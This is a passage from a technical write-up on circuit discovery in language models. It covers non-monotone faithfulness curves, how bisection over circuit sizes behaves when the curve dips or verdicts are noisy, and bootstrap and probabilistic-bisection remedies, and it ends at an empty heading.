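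Curves from single prompts are more erratic. Wu and Barez looked for circuits that explain Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answer to a single multiple-choice question from the MMLU benchmark. They scored the model by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one marketing question, the intact model scored 0.96, the corrupted run 0.53 and a circuit of 5,000 edges −0.13, which gives F = −1.57. On another question, the intact model scored 0.17 and the corrupted run 0.39, which made the denominator of F negative. A worse circuit therefore received a higher F, and a circuit of 250,000 edges that scored only 0.09 had F = 1.32.

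Wu and Barez averaged F over 152 astronomy questions, and it still fluctuated widely with circuit size, whereas on indirect object identification it mostly stayed between 0 and 1. The fluctuation may be partly due to averaging the ratios, since a few questions with tiny denominators can dominate the mean. Averaging the scores over prompts and then taking a single ratio is safer.

| Model and task | F before | F after | Fall | Measured by |
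|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, indirect object identification | above 3.20, size not given | 1, full model | more than 2.20 | Arad and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one MMLU question | 0, no edges | −1.57, 5,000 edges | 1.57 | Wu and Barez |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object identification with three names | 0, no edges | −0.85, about 1,625 edges | at least 0.85 | Rai and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small with adversarial training, indirect object identification | 0.97, 2,000 edges | 0.92, 4,000 edges | 0.05 | Elimadi |

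None of these rows shows a circuit that passes at τ = 0.85, fails when enlarged and passes again when enlarged further. Elimadi's curve shows this pattern at τ = 0.95. Curves clearly fall, sometimes a long way, but the published sizes are too far apart to show how often a fall breaks binary search at the usual thresholds.

Some curves look monotone. The curve for Elimadi's other GPT-2 model rose at every size quoted earlier. Arithmetic in Llama-3.1 is another example. With EAP-IG, its CMD averaged over addition and subtraction rounds to 0.00, so the CMD for each operation is below 0.01. Given how CMD weights each size, F must have been above 0.86 at 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges. This rules out a failure at those three sizes, but F could still have had almost any value at 1% of the edges.

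A random order can also produce a monotone curve. In the shared task, random circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 had a CMD of 0.75. A curve that stays at 0 up to half of the edges and then rises to 1 would have the same CMD, and it would be monotone but useless for finding a small circuit.

### Testing for a dip

A check can start with a coarse grid of sizes, each double the one before. For GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, this means testing 15 sizes from 1 to 16,384, about as many evaluations as the binary search. In the 1,024-component example, the circuit fails at 64, passes at 128 and 256, fails at 512 and passes at 1,024. The failure at 512 reveals the dip between 301 and 700.

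The same power-of-two grid would miss a dip from 301 to 500, because 256 and 512 both pass. A dip that begins at size a is certain to contain a power of two only if it lasts until size 2a − 1. Evenly spaced sizes are better for finding narrow dips at large sizes. For example, a grid with a spacing of 50 catches every dip at least 50 sizes wide. Any coarse grid can still miss a dip, but it limits how wide the missed dip can be.

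The grid should use the sizes of the circuits that the researcher actually runs. Hanna and colleagues remove edges that have no connection to the input or the output. On subject–verb agreement, this reduced an EAP circuit of 1,000 edges to 807, and left no edges in EAP circuits of 100 and 200. A curve plotted against the requested sizes would show failures at 100 and 200 edges, even though the circuit run at both points was empty.

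The evaluation should use the same prompts for every circuit size, and these should not be the prompts that produced the ranking. If the circuit of size 256 gets easier prompts than the circuit of size 512, the curve can appear to fall between them even if the larger circuit would do no worse on the same prompts. Using the same prompts also keeps the denominator of F the same.

The next step is to test whether an apparent dip exceeds sampling error. Rai and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared two circuits of equal size. They drew two bootstrap samples, each consisting of 200 prompts drawn at random with replacement from the 200 test prompts, and computed one circuit's faithfulness on both. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the absolute difference as that circuit's noise floor. They counted a shortfall as real only if it exceeded the larger of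 the two circuits' noise floors.

The median floor was 0.056 across all models and tasks, and 0.059 for indirect object identification in GPT-2. By that standard, a fall from 0.97 to 0.92 on 200 prompts could be noise. The floors ranged from 0.013 to 0.219, so it isn't safe to use one task's floor for another. Rai and colleagues also had to exclude a version of one task whose floor was about 1.22, because the intact and fully ablated models scored almost the same and the denominator was close to zero.

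A paired bootstrap is more sensitive for comparing two sizes on one curve than the noise floor of Rai and colleagues, which assumes the two measurements are independent. Two circuits that share most of their components tend to do poorly on the same prompts, so much of the noise cancels when both are measured on the same sample. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the prompts, computes F at both sizes on each sample, and records the drop in F. If the middle 95% of these drops lies entirely above zero, the fall is probably real.

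Suppose, with invented numbers, that F is 0.90 at the smaller size and 0.82 at the larger, on 200 prompts. The gap between the intact and corrupted models is 4.0 logits, and each circuit's logit difference has a standard deviation of 2.0 across prompts. The per-prompt difference between the two circuits has a standard deviation of only 1.2. Treating the gap as fixed gives:

| Method | Standard error of the fall | 95% interval for the fall of 0.08 |
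|---|---|---|
| Independent | √(2 × 2.0² / 200) / 4.0 = 0.050 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Paired | (1.2 / √200) / 4.0 = 0.021 | 0.04 to 0.12 |

The paired analysis detects a fall that the independent analysis misses, so the researcher can be fairly confident that the curve falls here. It is less certain that the curve falls below the threshold τ = 0.85. The larger circuit's F of 0.82 has a standard error of about (2.0 / √200) / 4.0 = 0.035, so it is less than one standard error below τ. The researcher would need more prompts to determine whether the larger circuit fails.

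Comparing many sizes also produces false alarms. A doubling grid over 1,024 components has ten pairs of neighbouring sizes. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a pair suggests that the curve isn't monotone, it's therefore best to measure that pair again on new prompts before drawing that conclusion.

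If the dip is still there, repeating the measurement with another ranking and another ablation helps locate the cause. A dip that disappears under a better ranking, as EAP's does on GPT-2 small, was caused by the original ranking. A dip that appears only under zero ablation probably comes from unnatural activations. One that remains after both changes more likely reflects components that really work against the task or depend on one another.

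A researcher who changes the ablation should use the new one for both the ranking and the evaluation. Arad and colleagues evaluated every circuit with corrupted inputs. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when the ranking also came from corrupted inputs, but 0.29 when it came from mean ablation. A researcher who changed the ablation for only the ranking or only the evaluation might mistake the effect of the mismatch for a property of the model.

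### Remedies and their costs

Signed ranking takes the least extra computation of the remedies, because it uses scores the researcher already has. It prevents dips below τ when effects are roughly additive, but it adds negative components last, and the resulting circuits' performance can overshoot by a wide margin. These circuits are useful for estimating how few components can perform the task, but they are a poor choice for describing what the model does.

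There is some disagreement about whether the overshoot or the dip is the greater fault. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods that correctly identify strongly negative components, because they include those components early, which lowers F. This is a fair objection to using CMD to rank methods, but the low F is still a problem for someone running a binary search, even when the method's scores are correct.

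Nikankin and colleagues combined the two orders by filling a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that have the highest positive scores, then choosing the rest by absolute score. They also tried integer programming, and keeping only edges whose sign was stable over ten bootstrap samples. The table gives CMD (lower is better) on validation prompts for indirect object identification.

| How edges are chosen | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 |
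|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score, greedy | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| Fixed share of positive edges | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.061 |
| Stable sign only | 0.097 | 0.285 | 0.035 |
| Integer programming | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

The fixed share nearly halved CMD for GPT-2, but the best share differs between models and tasks, so each case needs its own tuning. When Nikankin and colleagues combined the fixed share with integer programming, CMD on the public test prompts fell only from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for GPT-2 and rose for Gemma-2.

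Filtering by stable sign made CMD much worse for the two smaller models, although it raised CPR for all three. This may be because the filter mainly keeps reliably positive edges, which increase the overshoot. The filter is also more lenient than it looks. It keeps an edge if the interval μ ± 1.96σ/√10 excludes a cutoff near zero, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's score over the ten bootstrap samples. But σ already estimates the standard error of the score, so dividing by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow.

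Integer programming brought small gains at best and becomes slow as the number of edges grows. It also solves each size separately, so a larger circuit need not contain the smaller ones, and a failure at the larger size may not be due to the added edges. Because all these results are areas, they are at most indirect evidence that any of the three methods removes dips among small circuits.

There is more direct evidence that better edge scores help. On the three-name prompts, replacing EAP with EAP-IG raised F at 5% of the edges from −0.85 to 0.56, and scoring each edge by separate ablation raised it to 1.06. EAP-IG needs only modestly more compute than EAP. Separate ablation needs much more, and Rai and colleagues had enough compute to use it on GPT-2 small but not on models with around a million edges.

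Another option is to try several rankings and keep the best circuit at each size. Wu and Barez did this with ten rankings per question, one from the original wording and nine from paraphrases. On MMLU, circuits of 5,000 edges reached an average of 0.6 on their two-sided score, while the single ranking needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. The time per astronomy question rose from 9.5 to 132 seconds. Some of the improvement may be luck, since they chose each circuit by its score on the same question used to evaluate it. The best ranking can also change from one size to the next, so a larger circuit may not contain the smaller ones. Even a smoothly rising curve would therefore not show that adding components to a circuit never hurts performance.

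## What ordinary bisection returns on a curve that rises and falls

Bisection is binary search over circuit sizes. On a curve that dips back below τ, it still returns a circuit that passes, but the size of that circuit can depend on where the search started and even on how it rounds. This happens even if testing the same circuit twice always gives the same result, as we assume for now.

### The algorithm and its invariant

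With n ranked components, bisection works as follows:

1. Set the lower end, lo, to 0 and the upper end, hi, to n.
2. If hi − lo = 1, stop and return hi.
3. Otherwise, let mid be (lo + hi)/2, rounded down, and test the circuit made of the top mid components.
4. If the circuit passes, set hi to mid. If it fails, set lo to mid. Return to step 2.

Bisection doesn't need to test its two starting endpoints, because for any 0 < τ ≤ 1 the lower one (the empty circuit) fails and the upper one (the full model) passes.

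This stays true throughout the search, because step 4 moves lo only to sizes that fail and hi only to sizes that pass. Each test roughly halves the gap between lo and hi, so the search stops after at most log₂ n tests, rounded up, which is 10 tests for 1,024 components.

When the search stops, hi passes and hi − 1 fails, so the returned size is an upward crossing whether or not the curve is monotone.

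An upward crossing always lies between the first crossing and the stable crossing. It can't be smaller than the first crossing, which is the smallest size that passes. It can't be larger than the stable crossing, because the size just below it fails and every size at or above the stable crossing passes. Bisection must therefore return the first crossing when the two are equal, but the proof does not determine which upward crossing it returns when they differ.

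In *Testing Unateness Nearly Optimally*, Chen and Waingarten (2019) use the same search on a problem unrelated to neural networks. They study functions that assign 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. If each bit records whether a component is kept, and the function's value records whether the circuit passes, then a ranking is a path of strings from the empty circuit to the full model, with one bit changing at each step. Their lemma states that, for any such function, binary search along any path whose ends have different values finds two neighbouring strings with different values in O(log n) tests, so the number of tests grows at most in proportion to log n. They also warn that the pair it finds depends on the function in subtle ways that are hard to analyse, partly because each test depends on the results of earlier ones.

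### A run on the example curve

The invented model with 1,024 components passes only at sizes 120 to 300 and 701 to 1,024. Bisection from 0 to 1,024 goes as follows.

| Test | lo | hi | Size tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 | 512 | fails |
| 2 | 512 | 1,024 | 768 | passes |
| 3 | 512 | 768 | 640 | fails |
| 4 | 640 | 768 | 704 | passes |
| 5 | 640 | 704 | 672 | fails |
| 6 | 672 | 704 | 688 | fails |
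| 7 | 688 | 704 | 696 | fails |
| 8 | 696 | 704 | 700 | fails |
| 9 | 700 | 704 | 702 | passes |
| 10 | 700 | 702 | 701 | passes |

The search returns 701, the stable crossing, which is almost six times the first crossing of 120. It first tests size 512, which lies in the dip and fails, so it discards sizes 1 to 511, although 181 of them pass. The only upward crossing left in the range is 701, so the search must end there.

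If a circuit passes, its size is an upper bound on the size of the smallest passing circuit, whatever the shape of the curve, but a failure proves only that the tested circuit fails. The answer of 701 is therefore a correct but very loose upper bound.

The search tests 10 of the 1,023 sizes between its starting endpoints, and the other 1,013 do not affect the answer. If every circuit of size 1 to 511 passed, bisection would still return 701, even though a single component would be enough.

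A small change in the curve can also change the answer greatly. Suppose the dip covered sizes 301 to 511 instead of 301 to 700. Sizes 512, 256 and 128 would then pass, and the search would return 120. If the dip extended to 512, the search would return 513, more than four times as large, even though only one circuit's result had changed. Bisection returns the first crossing only if every tested size above that crossing passes, and the stable crossing only if every tested size below that crossing fails.

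The rounding rule can also change the result. On the XOR network, with nodes added in the order v₁ to v₆, the upward crossings are 1, 3 and 5. If bisection starts from 0 and 6 and rounds down, it tests 3 and then 1, and returns 1. If it rounds up, as Chen and Waingarten's version does, it tests 3 and then 2, and returns 3. If it starts from 2, which fails, and 6, it tests 4 and then 5, and returns 5.

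### Caps on the search range

Researchers sometimes cap the search well below the full model, and on a curve with a dip, the cap can change the result. With a cap of 280, the search on the example curve tests 140, 70, 105, 122, 113, 117, 119 and 120, and returns 120. Two people who ran the algorithm correctly on the same model and prompts could therefore report a size of 120 with this cap and 701 without one.

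The table gives the result for every possible cap, when the lower end is 0 and nobody tests the cap itself.

| Cap | Does the cap pass? | Size returned | Does that size pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 119 | no | the cap | no |
| 120 to 300 | yes | 120 | yes |
| 301 to 601 | no | 120 | yes |
| 602 to 700 | no | the cap | no |
| 701 to 1,024 | yes | 701 | yes |

A failing cap breaks the invariant that the upper end passes. With a cap of 400, the search recovers by luck, because its first test, at 200, passes and becomes a valid upper end. With a cap of 650, the first test, at 325, fails, and so does every later test, so the search returns 650, a failing size that it never tested. A cap of 51, or 5% of the components, has the same outcome. The correct report in such cases is that the search found no passing circuit, which is a weaker claim than that no circuit below the cap passes.

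A lower end that passes causes a similar error. Starting from 200 and 280, which both pass, bisection returns 201. The circuit just below it also passes, so 201 isn't a crossing. Chen and Waingarten's procedure avoids both errors by testing the two ends first and returning nothing if both pass or both fail. Any search that starts from ends other than 0 and n should include this check, which adds at most two tests.

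Capping the search range saves only a few tests, because each halving of the range removes just one. Capping GPT-2 small at 5% of its edges reduces the number of tests from 15 to 11, and checking the cap uses up one of the four saved. A low cap is still useful for finding a small upper bound on the smallest passing circuit. If the cap passes, it is a better starting point than the full model, because the answer can't exceed it. But a cap is a mistake when looking for the stable crossing, since the search then never tests anything above the cap.

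Using the same cap for two models doesn't make their sizes comparable. A cap of 30% of the components might fall before the dip in one model and after it in the other, so the search could return the first crossing for one and the stable crossing for the other. A reported size should therefore come with the starting range and whether its upper end passed.

### What a breaking point is worth

A circuit at an upward crossing is quasi-minimal, and its lowest-ranked component is a breaking point, meaning that removing it makes the circuit fail. Adolfi and colleagues introduced quasi-minimality for neural-network circuits as a relaxation of minimality, so that an efficient algorithm could still return something useful. The solution to their query is a circuit and one breaking point, and they point out that heuristics can steer the search towards smaller circuits. A good importance ranking is such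 a heuristic.

In the uncapped run, the breaking point is the component ranked 701st, but this is specific to the circuit that the search happened to return. The full model might pass without it, because the other 323 components could compensate for its loss. It may not even be important to the task, since the top 120 components pass without it.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the same limitation explains some puzzling results in circuit discovery. Existing methods often give very different results across tasks and analysis settings. This is less surprising if the methods find quasi-minimal circuits, because one model can contain many of them.

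### What more tests would buy

Hadad and colleagues set out three algorithms that trade tests for stronger guarantees. All three start from the full model and remove components.

Algorithm 4 is bisection, taken from Adolfi and colleagues. It searches over the number of components removed instead of the number kept, but it follows the same curve if it removes the lowest-ranked components first. Rounding down the number removed is the same as rounding up the number kept, so on the XOR network it returns {v₁, v₂, v₃} when it removes v₆ first.

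Algorithm 3, described earlier, finds a locally minimal circuit by repeating passes of one-at-a-time removal until a pass removes nothing. Algorithm 1 makes only the first pass.

The table compares them, assuming that the full model passes and the empty circuit fails.

| | Algorithm 4 (bisection) | Algorithm 1 (one pass) | Algorithm 3 (repeated passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in tests | O(log n) | O(n) | O(n²) |
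| Tests for 1,024 components | 10 | 1,024 | up to 524,800 |
| Tests for 32,491 edges | 15 | 32,491 | up to about 528 million |
| Guarantee for any test | passes, with one known breaking point | passes | passes, and every component is a breaking point |
| Guarantee for a monotone test | also the smallest passing size on the ranking | no smaller passing circuit inside it | same as one pass |

Without monotonicity, Hadad and colleagues prove only that one pass of Algorithm 1 visits a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. The algorithm may then move on to a circuit that has no breaking point. Suppose three components a, b and c contribute +0.9, +0.9 and −0.8 to F, and τ is 0.85. The full circuit has F = 1.0. Removing a lowers F to 0.1, which fails, so a stays, and b stays for the same reason. Removing c raises F to 1.8, which passes, so c goes. The pass ends with {a, b}, although either component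 would now be enough alone. A second pass would remove a and leave {b}.

Trying c first would have given a single component in one pass. Bisection on the ranking a, b, c also returns a single component, because all three circuits on that ranking pass the test. So one pass of removals can use more tests than bisection and still return a larger circuit.

On the example curve, a single pass that starts with the lowest-ranked component removes 323 components in a row, leaving the top 701, and then has to keep the component ranked 701st. Removing components one at a time in this order always reaches the stable crossing before a component has to be kept. The pass then tries removing each of the other 700 components while keeping the 701st, so the circuits it tests no longer consist of only the top-ranked components. The final circuit could be much smaller than 701 components, but the curve doesn't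 determine its size.

If the test is monotone, the circuit left after a single pass contains no smaller circuit that passes the test. A component that couldn't be removed from a larger circuit can't be removed from a smaller one either, so further passes would change nothing.

Even when the test is monotone, bisection does not guarantee that every component in the circuit it finds is necessary. Suppose a circuit passes exactly when it contains the component ranked 120th. This test is monotone and bisection correctly returns 120, but the other 119 components are superfluous, and one pass of removals would drop them all.

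Hadad and colleagues found the expected trade-off on a network of about thirty neurons that recognises handwritten digits. Bisection finished sooner than one-at-a-time removal but stopped at larger circuits. They designed this kind of test to be monotone, so dips in the curve probably don't explain the larger circuits. More likely, bisection kept unneeded neurons that came late in the removal order. In a related experiment they ordered the neurons by layer rather than by importance, and a better order might reduce the difference in size.

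The number of tests matters more when each test is slow. One version of the test certifies that a circuit stays close to the model over a whole region of inputs, and a single pass with it took about ten minutes on the digit network. A pass took about a third of a second when the test only ran the network on sample inputs. For a small model with fast tests, the time saved by bisection may not justify the weaker guarantee.

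All three algorithms can fail when components cancel, as the constant nodes in Niels and Iván's example do. Hadad and colleagues construct a similar network, with one node that outputs its input x, any number of pairs whose members output +x and −x (for x between 0 and 1), and an output node that adds everything up. One-at-a-time removal can't remove anything from it, however many passes it makes. Bisection also returns the whole network if the removal order separates the members of each pair in the way they specify. With that order and 511 pairs, all three algorithms return all 1,024 nodes when two would be enough. Only the full network passes, so the curve for that order is monotone and checking it for dips would not reveal the problem.

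With a single pair, however, bisection succeeds if the pair's two members come first in the removal order. It first removes half of the four nodes, which is the whole pair, and returns the two nodes that are needed. Algorithm 3 still returns all four. Removing components in blocks can skip over failing intermediate circuits that would stop one-at-a-time removal.

### Signs in a search log

The log of a single bisection run can't show whether the curve has a dip. After a failure the search tests only larger sizes, and after a pass it tests only smaller ones, so every failing size in the log is smaller than every passing size. The ten tests that led to 701 would have had the same results on a monotone curve with a crossing at 701. Evidence of a dip therefore has to come from outside the log.

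The clearest sign that the curve drops back below τ is an answer that changes with the starting range. If the curve never dropped back, every range with a failing lower end and a passing upper end would give the same answer. Getting 120 with a cap of 280 and 701 with no cap therefore proves that it does. Matching answers are much weaker evidence that the curve stays above τ. Caps of 1,024, 900 and 800 all return 701 because each search makes its first test inside the dip. Repeating the search with a cap well below the first answer is a better check. A cap of about 350, half of 701, fails, but the next test, at 175, passes.

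Another warning sign is a failure at the cap, the largest size in the search range. If any smaller size passes, the curve is not monotone, because the cap lies between that size and the full model, which passes by definition. If no smaller size tested passes, the search returns the cap, so a reported size equal to the cap is suspect even when the log shows no test of it.

A researcher may also find a passing size below a failing one by combining all the tests made on the same ranking, prompts and ablation, including earlier runs and any coarse grid. In the doubling grid from the previous section, 256 passes and 512 fails, so 701 is not the first crossing. When measurements are noisy, a single wrong result can produce the same pattern, so it's worth repeating the tests that disagree.

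It also helps to record F for each circuit, not just whether it passed. Suppose F were 0.80 at size 512 and 0.70 at size 640. Both sizes fail, which is consistent with a rising curve, but F has fallen by 0.10 between them. This drop makes the assumption behind discarding the smaller sizes doubtful, although it does not prove that a smaller circuit passes, since the curve could have peaked below 0.85. Testing a few of the smaller sizes would take little work and could avoid reporting a size that is almost six times too large.

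## Bisection when each measurement is noisy

Ordinary bisection treats every pass or fail result as correct. In practice, researchers estimate F from a finite sample of prompts, so a circuit that truly passes can fail on the sample, and a single wrong result sends the search to the wrong part of the range. Several algorithms tolerate wrong results by taking a moderate number of extra measurements, but they all assume that the curve crosses τ only once. To see how they work, suppose for now that the 1,024-component model meets this condition, with circuits failing at every size up to 700 and passing from 701 on.

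### The error in a single verdict

If F has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, as in the earlier bootstrap example, its average over m prompts has a standard error of 0.5/√m.

A circuit with a true F of 0.87 should pass a threshold of 0.85 by a margin of 0.02. With 70 prompts, the standard error is 0.060, three times that margin, and the circuit wrongly fails about 37% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error drops to 0.011 and the circuit wrongly fails about 4% of the time. The table gives the chance of a wrong verdict for other margins.

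| True F | 70 prompts | 443 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.855 | 47% | 42% | 33% |
| 0.87 | 37% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 2% | below 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 5% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same error rate. These figures assume that the sample average follows a normal distribution and that the gap between the intact and corrupted models is known exactly. In practice, verdicts will be somewhat less reliable, especially on tasks where that gap is small.

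### Repeats need fresh prompts

Repeating a measurement reduces the error only if the repeats are independent. Running a network twice on the same prompts with the same ablation produces the same activations, so the second result repeats any error in the first. Each repeat therefore needs a newly sampled set of prompts.

Counting reruns on the same batch as new evidence can make a result look far more certain than it is. Suppose a verdict is wrong 20% of the time and the circuit was equally likely to pass or fail beforehand. One failure gives odds of 4 to 1 that the circuit truly fails, and five failures on independent batches give 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. Five failures on one batch leave the odds at 4 to 1, because the reruns only repeat the first result.

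In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) study sorting with persistent errors, where each comparison is wrong with a fixed probability and repeating it always gives the same answer. No algorithm can then sort perfectly with even a modest constant probability, so they aim to put every item near its true position. They also give a search method that places a new item in a sorted list of n items to within α ln n positions with high probability, where α is at least 2 and depends on the error rate. For 1,024 items, that margin is at least 14 positions in either direction.

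That model would fit a circuit search in which every size had its own fixed batch of prompts. If all sizes share one batch, the errors at neighbouring sizes are also correlated, because the circuits have most of their components in common. A hard batch, for example, lowers F at every nearby size. Bisection on a shared batch is a noiseless search that takes 10 tests and finds an exact crossing of the sample's curve. That curve differs from the true one, which shifts the crossing, and more searching on the same batch can't reveal the shift. If F rises by 0.001 per component near the crossing, an error of one standard error moves the crossing by about 60 components with 70 prompts and by about 11 with 2,000.

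A shared batch is still better for checking for dips, but fresh batches are better for locating a crossing when prompts are plentiful. Templates can generate any number of sentences for indirect object identification, for example. Other tasks have a fixed supply of prompts, such as the 152 astronomy questions that Wu and Barez used. For those tasks, it makes sense to use every question at every size and treat the resulting crossing as a single noisy estimate.

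### Voting at each step

From here on, a query is one pass/fail verdict on a fresh batch of prompts, and p is the probability that the verdict is wrong. We assume p is 0.2 at every circuit size, the error rate for 443 prompts and a margin of 0.02.

If each verdict is correct 80% of the time, ordinary bisection on 1,024 components has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting the ten correct verdicts in a row that it needs. It cannot recover from an error because it never returns to a range it has discarded. Waeber, Frazier and Henderson warn in *Probabilistic Bisection Search for Stochastic Root Finding* that deterministic bisection on a noisy function fails almost surely.

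An early error often shows in the pattern of later results. Suppose the first test, at 512, wrongly passes. All the remaining tests are at smaller sizes, which truly fail, so without further errors the search records nine failures in a row and returns 512. If a search ends at or next to a size it tested early, after a long run of identical results, that size is worth retesting.

The simplest remedy is to repeat each test and take the majority result. A total failure probability of 1% over ten steps allows an error rate of 0.1% per step. If each test is wrong with probability p = 0.2, this takes 21 tests per step, or 210 in all.

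Voting takes fewer queries if it stops as soon as the result is clear. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) describes a rule that starts from even odds, updates them after each query and stops when the chance of error is small enough. At p = 0.2 each verdict multiplies or divides the odds by 4, so the rule stops when one verdict leads the other by five. This takes 8.3 queries per step on average, or about 83 in all.

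Voting wastes information because a batch with F = 0.60 and a batch with F = 0.84 both count as one failure. For an error rate of 0.1%, averaging F once over all the prompts takes about 5,970 prompts per step, while 21 votes of 443 prompts each take 9,300. More sophisticated algorithms that use only pass/fail verdicts also lose this information. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, expect that using the measured values could speed up their method but would not change the rate at which its error shrinks.

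### Search with backtracking

In 1994, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues introduced a binary search that can backtrack after an error. The search moves through a tree in which each node is a range of sizes and its two children are the halves of that range. At each node, it first retests the ends of the range. If the lower end now passes or the upper end now fails, the search probably chose the wrong half earlier, so it returns to the parent. Otherwise, it tests the middle and moves to one of the children.

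If each move is more likely than not to be in the right direction, the search drifts towards the correct crossing, and the number of queries grows only in proportion to log n. A single verdict per test may not be enough for this. With p = 0.2, the three tests at a node are all correct with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so the drift is very slow. Taking the majority of three verdicts for each test raises the probability to 0.72, but each move then takes nine queries. Going down ten levels takes roughly 23 moves and 205 queries, which is no better than simple majority voting. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal, 2017) also describes the method's constant factor as large and not optimal.

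Backtracking also works when the search range has no natural upper limit. *Compressed Communication Complexity of Longest Common Prefixes* (2018), a paper about comparing strings, applies it to exponential search, which tests positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it passes the target. The number of queries depends on the logarithm of the target's position rather than the logarithm of n. This could help with small circuits in large models. The base-2 logarithm is 8.2 for a crossing at 300 edges and 15.0 for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small.

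### Probabilistic bisection

Probabilistic bisection gives every possible crossing a probability and updates these probabilities after each query, without ever discarding a size. Horstein proposed the idea in 1963 for sending a number over a channel that flips some bits, when the sender can see what the receiver got. Burnashev and Zigangirov published a version for a finite list of positions in 1974. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2025), in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, suspect that computer scientists overlooked this version for decades because it was available only in Russian.

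The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each possible crossing the same probability, here 1/1,024.
2. Find the median size, where the crossing is equally likely to lie on either side, and test it.
3. If the circuit fails, multiply the probability of every larger crossing by 2(1 − p) and of every other crossing by 2p. If it passes, do the reverse.
4. Stop when a single crossing has a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of error. Otherwise, return to step 2.

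With p = 0.2, the two factors are 1.6 and 0.4. The first median is 512. The circuit fails at that size, so the probability that the crossing is above 512 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability that it is 512 or less falls to 0.2. The next median is the size at which the running total of the probabilities reaches 0.5. The total is 0.2 at 512, and each larger size adds 0.8/512 = 0.0015625, so the total reaches 0.5 after another 192 sizes, at 704. The table shows the first three queries, all with correct verdicts.

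| After testing | Crossing at 1–512 | 513–584 | 585–704 | 705–1,024 | Next median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% | 7.0% | 11.7% | 31.3% | 512 |
| 512, fails | 20.0% | 11.3% | 18.8% | 50.0% | 704 |
| 704, passes | 32.0% | 18.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 584 |
| 584, fails | 12.8% | 7.2% | 48.0% | 32.0% | 659 |

Now suppose the second verdict is wrong and 704 fails. The probability of a crossing at 704 or less drops to 20%, and the next median is 824. If 824 and the following median, 749, both correctly pass, this probability rises back to 51%, so two correct verdicts make up for the error.

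The median is a good size to test because it makes the answer as informative as possible. In *Twenty Questions with Noise*, Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012) measure the remaining uncertainty by entropy and prove that reducing it as much as possible at each step, as a generalisation of Horstein's policy does, is also best over the whole search. A finite list of sizes may have no exact median, in which case Dereniowski and colleagues choose at random between the two nearest sizes, with probabilities that make the split even on average.

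They prove that the expected number of queries is at most (log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + 3)/I(p) when every crossing is equally likely beforehand. I(p) is the number of bits of information in one verdict:

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

I(0.2) is 0.278, so with n = 1,024 and δ = 0.01 the bound is (10 + 6.64 + 3)/0.278, or about 71 queries. The older bound of Burnashev and Zigangirov replaces the 3 with log₂((1 − p)/p), which is 2 at p = 0.2, so it is slightly lower, at about 67 queries. The newer bound is lower only when p is below 1/9.

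All these calculations need a value for p. A researcher who assumes 0.2 when the true rate is 0.37 will shift the probabilities too far after each verdict and end up overconfident.

### The fewest queries that can suffice

Gu and Xu prove that, for a fixed p, any algorithm with a failure probability of at most δ needs on average at least about

(1 − δ) log₂ n / I(p) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))

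queries. The first term is the cost of finding the crossing. Picking one of 1,024 positions takes 10 bits, and a verdict supplies only 0.278 of a bit, so this term is 0.99 × 10/0.278, or about 36.

The second term is the cost of being sure. To confirm a crossing at k, one must establish both that k passes and that k − 1 fails, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. Each verdict shifts the base-2 logarithm of the odds by log₂ 4 = 2, in the right direction 80% of the time and in the wrong direction 20% of the time, for an average gain of 1.2. Reaching log₂ 100 = 6.64 takes about 5.5 queries for each of the two sizes, or 11 in all. (Dereniowski and colleagues quote the result without the factor of 2, which would halve this term.)

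The total is about 47 queries, compared with 10 without noise. The theorem's formula is exact only in the limit of large n, so at n = 1,024 it gives a rough estimate of the queries needed, not a strict minimum.

| Method, for n = 1,024, p = 0.2 and δ = 0.01 | Queries | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bisection without noise | 10 | exact |
| Gu and Xu's lower bound | 47 | asymptotic |
| Probabilistic bisection, Burnashev and Zigangirov | 67 | upper bound on the average |
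| Probabilistic bisection, Dereniowski and colleagues | 71 | upper bound on the average |
| Voting until one verdict leads by five | 83 | approximate average |
| Majority of 21 at each step | 210 | fixed |

Gu and Xu also give an algorithm that matches the lower bound for large n. It runs a quick search with a fairly high chance of error, then tests the candidate and its neighbour thoroughly, and starts again if either test disagrees with the search. At n = 1,024 this saves no queries, because one round takes about 75 under the explicit bound of Dereniowski and colleagues for the quick search.

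Probabilistic bisection takes 71 queries, slightly fewer than the 83 for voting until one verdict leads by five, but the voting method is much easier to program and explain. Probabilistic bisection has a larger advantage over fixed majorities, which take 210 queries. At 443 prompts per query, fixed majorities require running about 93,000 prompts through the model, compared with about 31,000 for probabilistic bisection.

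### Sizes near the threshold

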